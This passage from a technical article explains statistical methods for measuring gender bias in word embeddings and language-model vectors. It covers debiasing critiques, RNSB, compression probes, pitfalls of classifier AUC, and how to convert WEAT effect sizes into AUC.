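After debiasing, words also still tended to have neighbours that shared their original gender lean. Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. The correlation between this count and the word's own original lean was 0.741 before hard debiasing and 0.686 after. It was 0.773 in ordinary GloVe and 0.736 in GN-GloVe.

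They also repeated the three WEAT gender tests on the debiased embeddings, using first names as the gender words. All six p-values were below 0.05. The paper doesn't report effect sizes, but each test has 16 target words, so the normal approximation from earlier can convert the p-values to effect sizes. The largest p-value, 0.0467 for science and arts after hard debiasing, corresponds to an effect size of about 0.84.

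The reason is simple geometry. Hard debiasing changes the inner product of two words only by the product of their leanings:

w′ · v′ = w · v − (w · g)(v · g)

If two occupations each have a cosine of 0.08, the average lean that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, their inner product changes by 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. Even for two words with cosines of 0.3, it would change by only 0.09. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier trained on the labels of some of these words can predict the rest from their positions.

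Gonen and Goldberg conclude that both methods mostly hide the bias and that nobody should rely on them to make a model gender-neutral. Their experiments support this well if the goal is to stop stereotyped words from forming groups. Hard debiasing still raised the classifier's errors from 70 to about 445 of the 4,000 test words. The near-perfect results before debiasing were also partly guaranteed, because the labels came from the same vectors that the classifier used.

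It is less clear that the classifier recovered gender itself. The most female words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp", so a classifier could separate many of these words by topic, such as sport. This is still a concern because stereotypes reach systems partly through such topics, but removing the difference completely would also remove some of the words' meaning. Gonen and Goldberg did not repeat the experiment with a direction unrelated to gender. Doing so would have shown how much of the recovery is specific to gender and how much would happen after subtracting any direction from an embedding.

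Gonen and Goldberg report only accuracy, although people sometimes cite these results as AUCs. Accuracy is a fair measure here because the groups are equal in size, but it cannot be converted to an AUC. An accuracy of 88.88% is compatible with any AUC from 0.78 to 1, depending on how the classifier ranks the words on each side of its cutoff.

### RNSB

Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB) is a variant of transfer in which the classifier learns sentiment and then scores words for groups of people. In *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, Sweeney and Najafian (2019) trained a regularised logistic regression to tell negative words from positive ones, then used it to predict how likely each of several identity terms, such as nationalities, was to be negative. None of these terms should be more negative than the others, so RNSB measures how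 far the predictions are from being equal.

The calculation divides each term's probability by the total for all t terms, which gives shares p₁ to pₜ, and then compares the shares with a uniform distribution:

RNSB = Σ pᵢ log(t pᵢ)

If the classifier gives "man" a probability of 0.20 and "woman" 0.30, the shares are 0.4 and 0.6, and the RNSB is 0.020 with natural logarithms. Equal shares give an RNSB of zero. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03 would also give 0.020, so a report should include the probabilities as well as the RNSB.

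Unlike WEAT, RNSB can compare more than two groups at once. Sweeney and Najafian compared nationalities and found scores of 0.62 for GloVe, 0.19 for word2vec and 0.01 for ConceptNet, which draws on a more curated mix of sources. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) applied RNSB to emojis with different skin tones.

RNSB has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a stereotype from its reverse. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, fixed this for two groups. To measure gender bias in occupations, they trained the classifier on male and female pronouns and averaged the predicted probability of "female" over stereotypically male jobs (M) and stereotypically female jobs (F):

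score = (F − M) / (F + M)

A positive score means the jobs follow the stereotype, and a negative score means they go against it, for instance after too much debiasing. The pronouns were only "he", "him", "she" and "her", which is very little training data for a classifier with hundreds of weights.

Unlike AUC, Katô and Miyao's score depends on the size of the differences between probabilities. Suppose three male jobs get probabilities of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44, and three female jobs get 0.46, 0.47 and 0.48. Every female job ranks above every male job, so the AUC is 1. The averages are 0.42 and 0.47, so their score is only 0.056.

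### Compression

Accuracy and AUC measure how well the probe performs after training, but not how hard it was to reach that performance. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring both together by calculating how few bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

If Alice knows the gender of 1,000 users and Bob has only their vectors, she needs 1,000 bits, one per user, to send him the labels without using the vectors. She can use fewer bits by sending the labels in blocks. She sends the first block at one bit per label, and then both of them train the same probe on it. Each label in the next block takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. After each block, they retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far. Compression is 1,000 bits divided by the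 total number of bits Alice sends.

Here is an invented comparison of two embeddings, with the simplification that p is the same for every user in a block:

| | first 100 users | next 300 | last 600 | total bits | compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| embedding 1 | no probe yet | p = 0.9 | p = 0.9 | 237 | 4.2 |
| embedding 2 | no probe yet | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | 412 | 2.4 |

The final probes perform equally well, but gender is easier to extract from the first embedding because 100 examples are enough to train its probe. Higher compression therefore indicates that gender is easier to extract.

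Voita and Titov tested this on parts of speech in ELMo. As a control, they gave each word a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. At one layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones. The difference in compression was much clearer, at 53 for the real tags and 10 for the random ones.

Compression needs a baseline too, and as with AUC, shuffling the labels gives the value to expect by chance. If 28.3% of users are women, Alice can save bits just by knowing that most users are men, so the compression is about 1.16 even if the vectors contain no gender information. Compression can also fall below 1, because a label takes more than one bit to encode when the classifier confidently predicts the wrong one.

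Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov applied the measure to gender, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) later used the same kind of probe. For the language model RoBERTa, Orgad and colleagues found a compression of 10.12 when the probe predicted the gender of the person in a biography. When it predicted the stereotypical gender of unseen professions, compression was only 0.96, so the probe did no better than one bit per label. The two results come from different datasets, and Orgad and Belinkov warn that the choice of dataset can change such results considerably. Still, the gap shows that a high score for gender decoding is a poor measure of stereotypes.

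Orgad and colleagues also report that compression tracks biased behaviour better than CEAT does. However, a single compression value should be read with caution, because in one of their baselines an untrained RoBERTa with random weights reached 5.61 on the biographies, while a version trained to predict occupations reached 4.12. This is probably because the biographies contain words like "she" and "his", and even an untrained network passes on enough of its input for a probe to detect them.

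## What inflates or hides a classifier's AUC

The same kind of probe can reach an AUC of 1.0 on one set of sentences and 0.7 on another, even with vectors from the same language model. The difference usually comes from the wording of the test sentences, a small sample, another label correlated with gender, or a probe that has memorised its training data.

### Sentences that name a gender

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* shows how much the wording of sentences affects AUC. Hai and Li wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differ only in a gendered word, such as "The man works as a lawyer" and "The woman works as a lawyer". A logistic regression on the sentence vectors reached an AUC of 1.000 for all six language models they tested. Logistic regression also reached 1.000 for race, religion and age.

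An AUC of 1.000 for every model cannot show which model separates the genders most clearly. Hai and Li therefore also measured the separation s, the distance between the two groups' average vectors in units of the spread within the groups. If the scores in each group follow a normal curve, the best possible AUC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. This is already 0.998 at s = 4, where the AUC is saturated, meaning that larger separations barely raise it.

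They repeated the test with 300 sentences, of which only 30% named a gender. The rest used words like "person", and their labels were random. These are the results for four of the models:

| model | separation | AUC, every sentence names a gender | AUC, 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.4 | 1.000 | 0.699 |
| GPT-2 XL | 18.7 | 1.000 | 0.715 |
| BERT | 13.3 | 1.000 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 1.000 | 0.686 |

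An auditor might read 0.70 as moderate bias, but most of the drop follows from the share of sentences that name a gender. Call that share α, and suppose the probe gives neutral sentences scores halfway between the two groups. The chance of ranking a pair correctly depends on how many of its two sentences name a gender:

| sentences that name a gender | share of pairs | chance of the correct order |
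|---|---|---|
| both | α² | Φ(s/√2) |
| one | 2α(1 − α) | Φ(s/(2√2)) |
| neither | (1 − α)² | 1/2 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the highest AUC that any probe can expect. When s is large, both values of Φ are nearly 1, and the formula shrinks to

maximum AUC = 0.5 + α(2 − α)/2

For α = 0.3, the maximum AUC is 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.7/2 = 0.755. Counting pairs gives the same answer. In 49% of pairs, neither sentence names a gender, and the probe gets half of those right by chance, so it gets 24.5% of all pairs wrong. GPT-2 Small's AUC of 0.699 is a little below the maximum, and Hai and Li attribute the gap to the small training sample.

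The formula assumes that neutral sentences contain no clue to the label, which is rarely true of real text. For example, a CV without the word "she" may still mention a nursing degree. Hai and Li made the labels of neutral sentences follow occupational stereotypes three times out of four. The AUC then stayed at 0.64 to 0.69 even with hardly any gendered words, where the formula predicts close to 0.5.

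Accuracy drops similarly on real letters of recommendation. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) used 8,992 letters for applicants to an American medical residency programme. They fine-tuned language models to classify the applicants' gender instead of training probes on frozen embeddings. One model, DistilBERT, was 99.9% accurate with pronouns and titles left in, and 63.3% accurate after the researchers changed the male terms to female ones.

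Because 69% of the letters were for men, calling every applicant male would have been more accurate than DistilBERT, whose 63% accuracy Alexander and colleagues describe as well above chance. DistilBERT still detected a weak signal, classifying 40% of the women as female compared with 26% of the men. An AUC calculated from these yes-or-no answers would be about 0.57.

An analyst can check for saturation by counting how many texts name a gender and comparing the AUC with the value the formula gives. An AUC clearly above that value suggests that the vectors contain gender information beyond the explicit gender words. Deleting those words and rerunning the probe, as Feng and colleagues did, tests this directly.

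Comparisons between models should use the same texts for each model, preferably with few of them gendered. The separation can also help, but it must be estimated carefully. With 300 texts and vectors of 768 numbers, the obvious calculation gave a separation of 3.24 when the true value was zero. Hai and Li reduced this to 0.50 by estimating the group difference twice, on separate halves of the data. The separation also depends on how the texts are worded. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8 when they replaced their template sentences with more natural paraphrases, while the AUC only fell to 0.984.

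### Too few items to tell

Suppose a held-out set contains 50 women and 50 men. If the vectors contain no gender information, the formula from the previous section gives the AUC a standard deviation of 0.058. A one-sided test at the 5% level then requires an AUC of at least 0.595, which is 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5. An AUC of 0.59 is therefore not significant, although it might look like a clear signal.

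Cross-validation needs a wider margin than a single held-out set, whose labels play no part in training. In cross-validation, every item is used for training in some folds and for testing in another. If two users with similar vectors happen to share a label and are in different folds, each helps the probe classify the other, so the same coincidence affects the AUC twice.

Hai and Li multiply the standard deviation by 1.4, slightly more than the largest increase they measured in properly sampled data. With 50 women and 50 men, this raises the cutoff from 0.595 to 0.634. In their simulations without any signal, the unadjusted test gave false positives 6.7% to 11% of the time, compared with 1.7% to 4.1% for the adjusted test. The factor of 1.4 comes from their set-up, so it may not suit every dataset. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole cross-validation is safer, because the shuffled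 runs have the same extra spread.

The opposite mistake is to treat a result that is not significant as evidence that the embeddings contain no gender information. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC at the one-sided 5% level, an analyst with equal groups needs a total of roughly

n = 2.06 / (AUC − 0.5)²

held-out items. Cross-validation with the wider margin needs 1.4², or 1.96, times as many.

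| true AUC | single held-out set | cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 820 | 1,600 |
| 0.60 | 210 | 400 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 100 |

Gender bias is much harder to detect when few texts are gendered. If 5% of the texts name a gender and the others contain no clue, even a perfect probe has an expected AUC of only 0.549, and the analyst needs about 870 held-out texts to detect the bias reliably. A real probe needs more because it also has to learn the gender pattern from a few examples. Hai and Li recommend calling a result from a smaller sample "underpowered", not "unbiased".

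It is best to choose the smallest AUC worth detecting before the audit and calculate the sample size from it. If the data are already fixed, the confidence interval shows how precisely they measure the AUC. An interval from 0.48 to 0.70, for example, is compatible with no gender information and with quite a lot.

Running many probes also produces false alarms. Hai and Li estimate that 24 tests on data without any signal would give at least one false alarm 83% to 95% of the time with the unadjusted margin. Using the wider margin and dividing the significance level by the number of tests reduced this to 3% or less in their main simulations. Picking the best layer instead of the last one raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.060 in their data. Part of such a gain can be luck if the analyst picks the layer by its test score, so the analyst should use a separate part of the data to choose it.

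### When another label predicts gender

Suppose a sample has 100 women and 100 men. Eighty of the women and 30 of the men are nurses, and everyone else is an engineer. A score of 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers predicts gender without any embedding:

| woman | man | pairs | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | engineer | 80 × 70 = 5,600 | correct |
| engineer | nurse | 20 × 30 = 600 | wrong |
| same job as the man | same job as the woman | 2,400 + 1,400 = 3,800 | tie |

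Ties count as half, so the AUC is (5,600 + 1,900)/10,000 = 0.75. In general, the AUC obtainable from another label with two values is

0.5 + |share of women with the label − share of men with the label| / 2

If the vectors reveal nothing about gender beyond a person's job, no probe can have a true AUC above 0.75 in this sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit the imputation ceiling. A probe that scores 0.74 may have learned only to recognise nurses. A score of 0.85 would mean that the vectors also contain other information about gender, if the sample is large enough.

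The reverse does not hold, because a score below the ceiling can still hide gender information. To find it, the analyst needs the conditional AUC, which compares female nurses only with male nurses and female engineers only with male engineers. The two results are then averaged, weighted by the number of pairs:

conditional AUC = (2,400 × AUC among nurses + 1,400 × AUC among engineers) / 3,800

Here are invented probe scores for the same 200 people, where a higher score means "more likely female":

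| | women | men |
|---|---|---|
| nurses | 2 | 1 |
| engineers | 4 | 3 |

Within each job, every woman scores higher than every man, so the conditional AUC is 1. But female nurses score lower than male engineers, so 5,600 pairs are in the wrong order. The overall AUC is (3,800 + 600)/10,000, or 0.44. An analyst who looked only at the overall AUC would conclude that the scores barely reveal gender, although anyone who also knew each person's job could use the scores to identify gender without error.

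This can easily happen after debiasing. In the example, the women and the men have the same average score, 2.4. LEACE, a popular debiasing method, changes the vectors just enough to give both groups the same average vector. A logistic regression trained on those vectors then does best by giving everyone the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 on the data used for debiasing.

He and colleagues prove that when such a method makes the overall averages of women and men equal, it leaves women and men with different averages within at least one job, unless it also removes the average difference between nurses and engineers. If women and men had the same average within each job, their overall averages would still differ, because more of the women are nurses.

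The test used embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The attribute to infer was whether the patient had a chest tube, not gender. The other label was a collapsed lung, which appeared in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without one. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. TC-LEACE in the table is the paper's own method, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead of overall.

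| embeddings | overall AUC | conditional AUC |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.934 | 0.870 |
| after LEACE | 0.804 | 0.771 |
| after TC-LEACE | 0.857 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the overall AUC was below 0.886, so a comparison with the diagnosis would have shown no problem. But the tube was still fairly easy to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. The overall AUC also makes TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE, although the two conditional AUCs are nearly equal. Each test fold had only 34 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung, so the result for that group is uncertain.

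Another debiasing method made the problem worse. It subtracts the average difference between the two groups from the vectors of one group. In the nursing example, this would move all women away from the nurses, so a female nurse would stand out among her male colleagues. For the X-rays, the method raised the conditional AUC of a small neural network from 0.877 to 0.944.

He and colleagues also tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes, using celebrity photographs labeled for 34 visible attributes such as smiling, blond hair and earrings. Very few pairs had "male" as the attribute to infer, so this is not mainly a test of gender either. After LEACE, the conditional AUC averaged 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the model. The overall AUC was only about 0.003 higher on average, because the two attributes in most pairs were only weakly related. Conditioning matters most when the other label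 is strongly related to gender, as many occupations are.

A classifier's AUC can also fall when another label correlates with gender in the training data. Hai and Li selected training sentences so that gender correlated with whether a sentence described a profession or a character trait. At the strongest correlation they tried, the AUC on balanced test data fell from 0.699 to 0.615. The results at intermediate levels were erratic, so only the overall drop is informative.

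An analyst who has such a label should report the AUC from the label alone, the overall AUC and the conditional AUC. They should also report the AUC for each job, because an average can hide a job in which gender is easy to predict. The choice of label to condition on depends on the purpose of the audit. If the concern is privacy, the 0.75 from the job alone still matters, because a stranger could use someone's job to guess their gender. Conditioning on several labels at once quickly leaves too few people in each group.

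### Memorised items and control tasks

Overfitting inflates the AUC when the held-out data include items the probe was trained on. When Hai and Li deliberately drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, so that some appeared more than once, false alarms rose to 12% even with the wider margin.

Comparing two versions of cross-validation can reveal such leakage. One version keeps related items in the same fold, and the other assigns them at random. The two AUCs differed by at most 0.011 in Hai and Li's data, where every context appeared with both genders. A much larger difference would suggest that the probe recognises particular items.

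Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation more directly. Their control task assigns each word a fixed random label, like the random tags in Voita and Titov's test, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

They tried this with parts of speech and vectors from ELMo:

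| probe | real labels | random labels | selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the large network could have reached much of its accuracy by memorising words. Shrinking the network and adding a suitable penalty on large weights both helped. The most popular remedy, dropout, randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but it did not reliably help.

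For gender, the control task should give random labels to whatever the probe might memorise, such as professions. The earlier probe separated male-dominated from female-dominated professions with an AUC of 1.0, but the same 16 professions could appear in both the training and test folds. A control would divide those professions into two random groups and retrain the probe. If the AUC were still close to 1, the original result would not be evidence of stereotypes.

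The control is less useful when no profession appears in both the training and the test data. A probe then cannot learn the random labels of the test professions, so the control AUC should be about 0.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task only as random labels for the inputs. But if every sentence gets its own random label, the control only estimates chance and does not detect memorised professions.

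Selectivity can also be computed with AUC, by subtracting the control probe's AUC from the real probe's. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, where their probes predicted whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when inserted into a run without reasoning. They also kept all states from the same question in one fold.

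*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random labels do not resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best probe for the task just memorises words. This makes the size of the selectivity hard to interpret.

The other criticism is that a high control score may be due to the vectors and not the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other evidence had suggested the opposite. Vectors that make it easy to tell words apart also make random labels easy to learn. Hewitt and Liang found something similar in ELMo, where the first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second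 (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

Selectivity is therefore better for comparing probes on the same vectors than for comparing embeddings. If the control AUC is well above 0.5, the analyst should first keep each profession, or each person, within a single fold and rerun the real probe. Memorising those items cannot explain the AUC that remains.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

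A linear probe adds up weighted numbers, so it misses some patterns. Suppose one number in each vector is −1 for half the women, 1 for the other half, and 0 for all the men. Both groups average zero and no single cutoff separates them, but a probe that can square the number separates them perfectly. A linear probe's AUC might therefore be low even when a more flexible classifier would find gender information.

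With small samples, more flexible probes usually performed worse than linear ones. Hai and Li compared three kinds of probe in 72 tests with 300 sentences each, covering gender, race, religion and age. The median AUC difference from the linear probe was −0.068 for a support vector machine with curved boundaries and −0.015 for a small neural network. The network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four tests, and by at most 0.035. The support vector machine never beat it by more than 0.005. The linear probe detected a signal in 69 tests, compared with 46 and 53 for the other two.

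The face embeddings of He and colleagues gave the opposite result. After LEACE, a linear probe had an average overall AUC of 0.538 to 0.554 on new faces, while a neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903. This is probably because He and colleagues had about 160,000 images, enough to train a network well, and because LEACE removes the kind of difference that a linear probe relies on.

For ordinary embeddings and a few hundred items, a linear probe is a sensible default. After linear debiasing, a low linear AUC is weak evidence that the gender information is gone, so the analyst should also train a nonlinear probe, use as much data as possible, and report both AUCs. An analyst who highlights only the better probe should choose it on separate validation data, as was done in the face experiments, because picking the higher of two test scores inflates the AUC.

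## How the WEAT effect size and classifier AUC are related

A WEAT association score is the output of a linear classifier, so WEAT is similar to a probe. One can estimate the probe's AUC from the WEAT effect size if both use the same direction in the embedding and compare the same two groups. Otherwise, the two results can disagree completely.

### The classifier inside WEAT

The comparison with RIPA showed that, once every vector has length 1, an association score is an inner product with a gender direction g:

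s(w, A, B) = w · g, where g = mean vector of A − mean vector of B

A linear probe makes the same calculation, with the entries of g as its weights. It classifies words with positive scores as male and words with negative scores as female. Logistic regression finds its weights by optimization, whereas WEAT computes them directly from two averages.

WEAT then applies this classifier to the target words in X and Y. This is a form of transfer, because the direction comes from gender words and the test items are career and family words. The target words do not affect g, so WEAT needs no held-out set, unlike a probe trained on the target words.

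Responsibly takes the algebra one step further. Averaging the scores over each target set and subtracting gives:

difference in means = (mean vector of X − mean vector of Y) · g

The difference therefore depends on two directions, one from family words to career words and the other from female words to male words. It is zero when the two directions are perpendicular.

### From effect size to AUC

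Let Δ be the difference between the mean scores of X and Y, and v the average variance within the two sets. Cohen's d is Δ / √v. For sets of equal size, the earlier formula for the WEAT effect size, written d_W here, becomes:

d_W = Cohen's d / √(1 + (Cohen's d)²/4)

Solving this for Cohen's d gives the conversion:

Cohen's d = d_W / √(1 − d_W²/4)

Statisticians use the same formula to convert a correlation to Cohen's d. Metsämuuronen (2026), in *General formulae for transforming Pearson’s r to the scale of Cohen’s d*, gives the standard version for two equal groups as 2r / √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between a score and group membership. When the target sets are the same size, r is exactly half the WEAT effect size. This also shows why the effect size cannot exceed 2, since a correlation cannot exceed 1.

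The next step is to draw one word at random from each set. If the scores in both sets follow normal curves with variance v, the difference between the two drawn scores also follows a normal curve, with mean Δ and variance 2v. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(Cohen's d / √2)

Austin and Steyerberg (2012) derive this formula for medical predictions in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*. Their derivation also covers groups with different variances, as long as v is the unweighted average of the two variances.

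| WEAT effect size | Cohen's d | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 2.27 | 0.95 |
| 1.8 | 4.13 | 0.998 |

Reversing the sign of the effect size changes the AUC to one minus its value, so an effect size of −1.0 corresponds to an AUC of 0.21. In the one-word tests that Ethayarajh and colleagues describe, where the effect size is 2 or −2, the AUC is 1 or 0, because there is only one pair to rank.

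The conversion assumes the population standard deviation. If the software divides by N − 1, the analyst should first multiply the effect size by √(N / (N − 1)), where N is the number of target words. For the three gender tests of 2017, the conversion gives estimated AUCs of about 0.82 for maths and arts, 0.88 for science and arts, and more than 0.999 for male and female names. With eight words per set there are 64 pairs, so an AUC of 0.82 means that about 53 pairs are in the stereotypical order.

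Unequal sets need a different formula. If p and q are the shares of the target words in X and Y, then

Cohen's d = d_W / √(1 − pq d_W²)

With sets of 90 and 10 words, an effect size of 1.5 gives a Cohen's d of 1.68 and an AUC of 0.88. The formula for equal sets would give 2.27 and 0.95.

An AUC is easier to interpret than an effect size, but it does not show whether the association is large enough to matter. In the earlier comparison of two embeddings, the difference in means was 0.200 in one and 0.002 in the other. Counting pairs gives AUCs of 0.88 and 0.97, so the embedding with the smaller difference has both the higher AUC and the higher effect size.

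### When the formula and the pair count differ

In the eight-word example, the career word scores higher than the family word in 15 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.94. The exception is the pair "executive" (0.02) and "cousins" (0.04). The effect size of 1.63 converts to an AUC of 0.98.

With 16 pairs and no ties, the AUC moves in steps of 1/16, so it can't take a value between 0.94 and 1. An AUC of 0.98 corresponds to about 0.4 pairs in the wrong order, and the real words have one such pair. The choice of standard deviation accounts for about half of the remaining gap. If Cohen's d uses the sample variance within each set, it falls from 2.80 to 2.43, and the corresponding AUC falls to 0.96. The scores also don't follow a normal curve, since three family words score between −0.10 and −0.06 and "cousins" scores far from all of them.

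Outliers can produce much larger gaps, as in these invented scores:

| career words | family words | effect size | AUC from pairs | AUC from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, −0.06 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the first row, every career word scores above every family word, but the score of 0.41 increases the standard deviation so much that the effect size stays modest. In the second row, both sets average zero, although three of the four career words score above every family word. He and colleagues make the same point about debiased embeddings, where giving two groups equal averages does not force the AUC of every linear score to 0.5.

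Austin and Steyerberg tested the formula on simulated data. When the variable was normally distributed across all subjects, the formula was very accurate up to an AUC of about 0.8 to 0.9. It was least accurate for the log-normal distribution, which is strongly skewed. They also tested it on records of 9,298 heart attack patients, where age predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.759 and the formula gave 0.760.

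Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Not normal*. They drew 2,000 pairs of samples for each combination of sample size, skew, variance and difference in means. Cohen's d stayed accurate, but the probability calculated from it was biased when the group means differed. Its confidence intervals also missed the true value too often, particularly with skewed scores or unequal variances.

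An analyst who has the individual scores should therefore compute the AUC by counting pairs. The formula is most useful for published results that give only an effect size. It is least reliable when the effect size is high. An effect size above about 1.3 converts to an AUC near 0.9, and short word lists make it hard to check whether the scores are normally distributed.

### When a probe chooses another direction

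So far, the AUC has measured how well the scores along g separate X from Y. A probe trained to separate them learns its own direction, and g may be far from the best one.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* gives the AUC for any direction when both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread and correlations. The best linear probe reaches Φ(s/√2), where s is the separation from the previous section. For a direction at an angle θ to the best one, measured after rescaling the embedding so that the words in each group vary equally in all directions, the formula becomes:

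AUC = Φ(s cos θ / √2)

The fixed direction captures only the fraction cos θ of the separation. For s = 4, the results are:

| angle between g and the best direction | WEAT effect size | AUC along g | AUC of the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.79 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 60° | 1.41 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| 80° | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.998 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.998 |

In an embedding with 300 numbers per word, there are many directions nearly at right angles to g, so two groups can easily differ along one of them. (A real probe has to estimate the best direction from a limited sample. With few training words, it can do worse than g.)

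A two-dimensional example shows the extreme case. Let "he" be at (0.6, 0.8) and "she" at (−0.6, 0.8), so g is (1.2, 0) and only the first number affects the association score. An analyst compares two outdoor jobs, labelled stereotypically male, with two indoor jobs, labelled stereotypically female:

| job | vector | association score |
|---|---|---|
| farmer | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.34 |
| gardener | (−0.28, 0.96) | −0.34 |
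| accountant | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.34 |
| librarian | (−0.28, −0.96) | −0.34 |

Both pairs of jobs average zero, so the effect size is 0 and the AUC along g is 0.5. A probe trained on other outdoor and indoor jobs with similar vectors would put all its weight on the second number and reach an AUC of 1. It would have learned to tell outdoor jobs from indoor ones, a difference that coincides with the analyst's gender labels.

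Schröder and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the difference between two words is at right angles to the difference between "he" and "she". They also note that the effect size is undefined if all the target words have the same score, because the standard deviation is then zero. This is awkward because one would expect a perfectly neutral embedding to give identical scores.

Whether the probe in this example has found gender bias depends on how a system uses the vectors. A system that ranks jobs by how much closer they are to "he" than to "she" would treat the outdoor and indoor jobs alike on average. But a hiring model trained on past decisions could learn to favor outdoor jobs and, through them, men. Schröder and colleagues make a similar argument about the classifier that Gonen and Goldberg trained on debiased embeddings. They argue that either the debiasing was incomplete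 or the word groups differed in other ways that happen to correlate with gender, so they do not accept the classifier's success as evidence against cosine-based measures.

### How many directions contain gender?

Studies of debiasing seem to disagree about how many directions a probe could use. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to recognise gendered words in a GloVe embedding and removed the direction it used, in each of 35 rounds. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

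Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, subtracted the average female vector from the average male vector and removed the resulting direction from every word's vector. With two classes, this single step reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while the earlier method needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. A neural network still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy.

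The two results are compatible because they involve removing different directions. Ravfogel and colleagues used a support vector machine, whose direction depends mainly on the words near the boundary between the groups. Removing that direction can leave the male and female averages far apart, so the next classifier finds another direction that separates them. *LEACE* (2023) proves that removing the difference between the averages is enough to stop a linear probe from telling the groups apart on the data used to calculate those averages. The proof holds for any convex loss, including logistic regression's.

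WEAT's g is also a difference between averages, but the averages are of the word vectors in A and B, each scaled to length 1. Haghighatkhah and colleagues calculated their direction from 15,000 gendered words and then ran WEAT with first names. The names still differed slightly along other directions, and the three gender tests gave scores of 0.17, 0.19 and 0.11 instead of zero.

They then removed 34 random directions, and repeated this 500 times. A linear probe was already at chance before these removals, but the career test score still fell, on average, to about 0.008, the score after 35 rounds of the earlier method. A lower WEAT score after debiasing can therefore come from the loss of dimensions unrelated to gender. An analyst can check for this by removing the same number of random directions and comparing the results.

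### When the probe predicts another label

The two measures can also disagree when they use the same direction, because they may compare different groups. On a podcast service, a WEAT could compare podcasts by testing whether sports podcasts are closer to male users than true crime podcasts are. A gender probe would instead compare users by predicting whether each one is male or female.

Suppose the service has six men and six women, whose vectors have only two numbers:

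| vector | men | women |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 2 | 1 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 2 |

Four of the six men are on the right, compared with two of the women. Men and women occupy the same four positions, so even the best probe has an AUC of only 0.67.

The average man is at (0.2, 0) and the average woman at (−0.2, 0), so g is (0.4, 0). Two sports podcasts are at (0.28, 0.96) and (0.6, −0.8), and two true crime podcasts are at (−0.28, 0.96) and (−0.6, −0.8). Their association scores are 0.11 and 0.24 for sports, and −0.11 and −0.24 for true crime. The effect size is 1.88, close to its maximum, and the AUC for telling the two genres apart is 1.

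WEAT uses only the average of each group of users, so it doesn't measure how much the groups overlap. Moving the two averages closer together along the same line would shorten g and shrink every association score by the same proportion, so the effect size would not change. But the probe would separate men from women less well.

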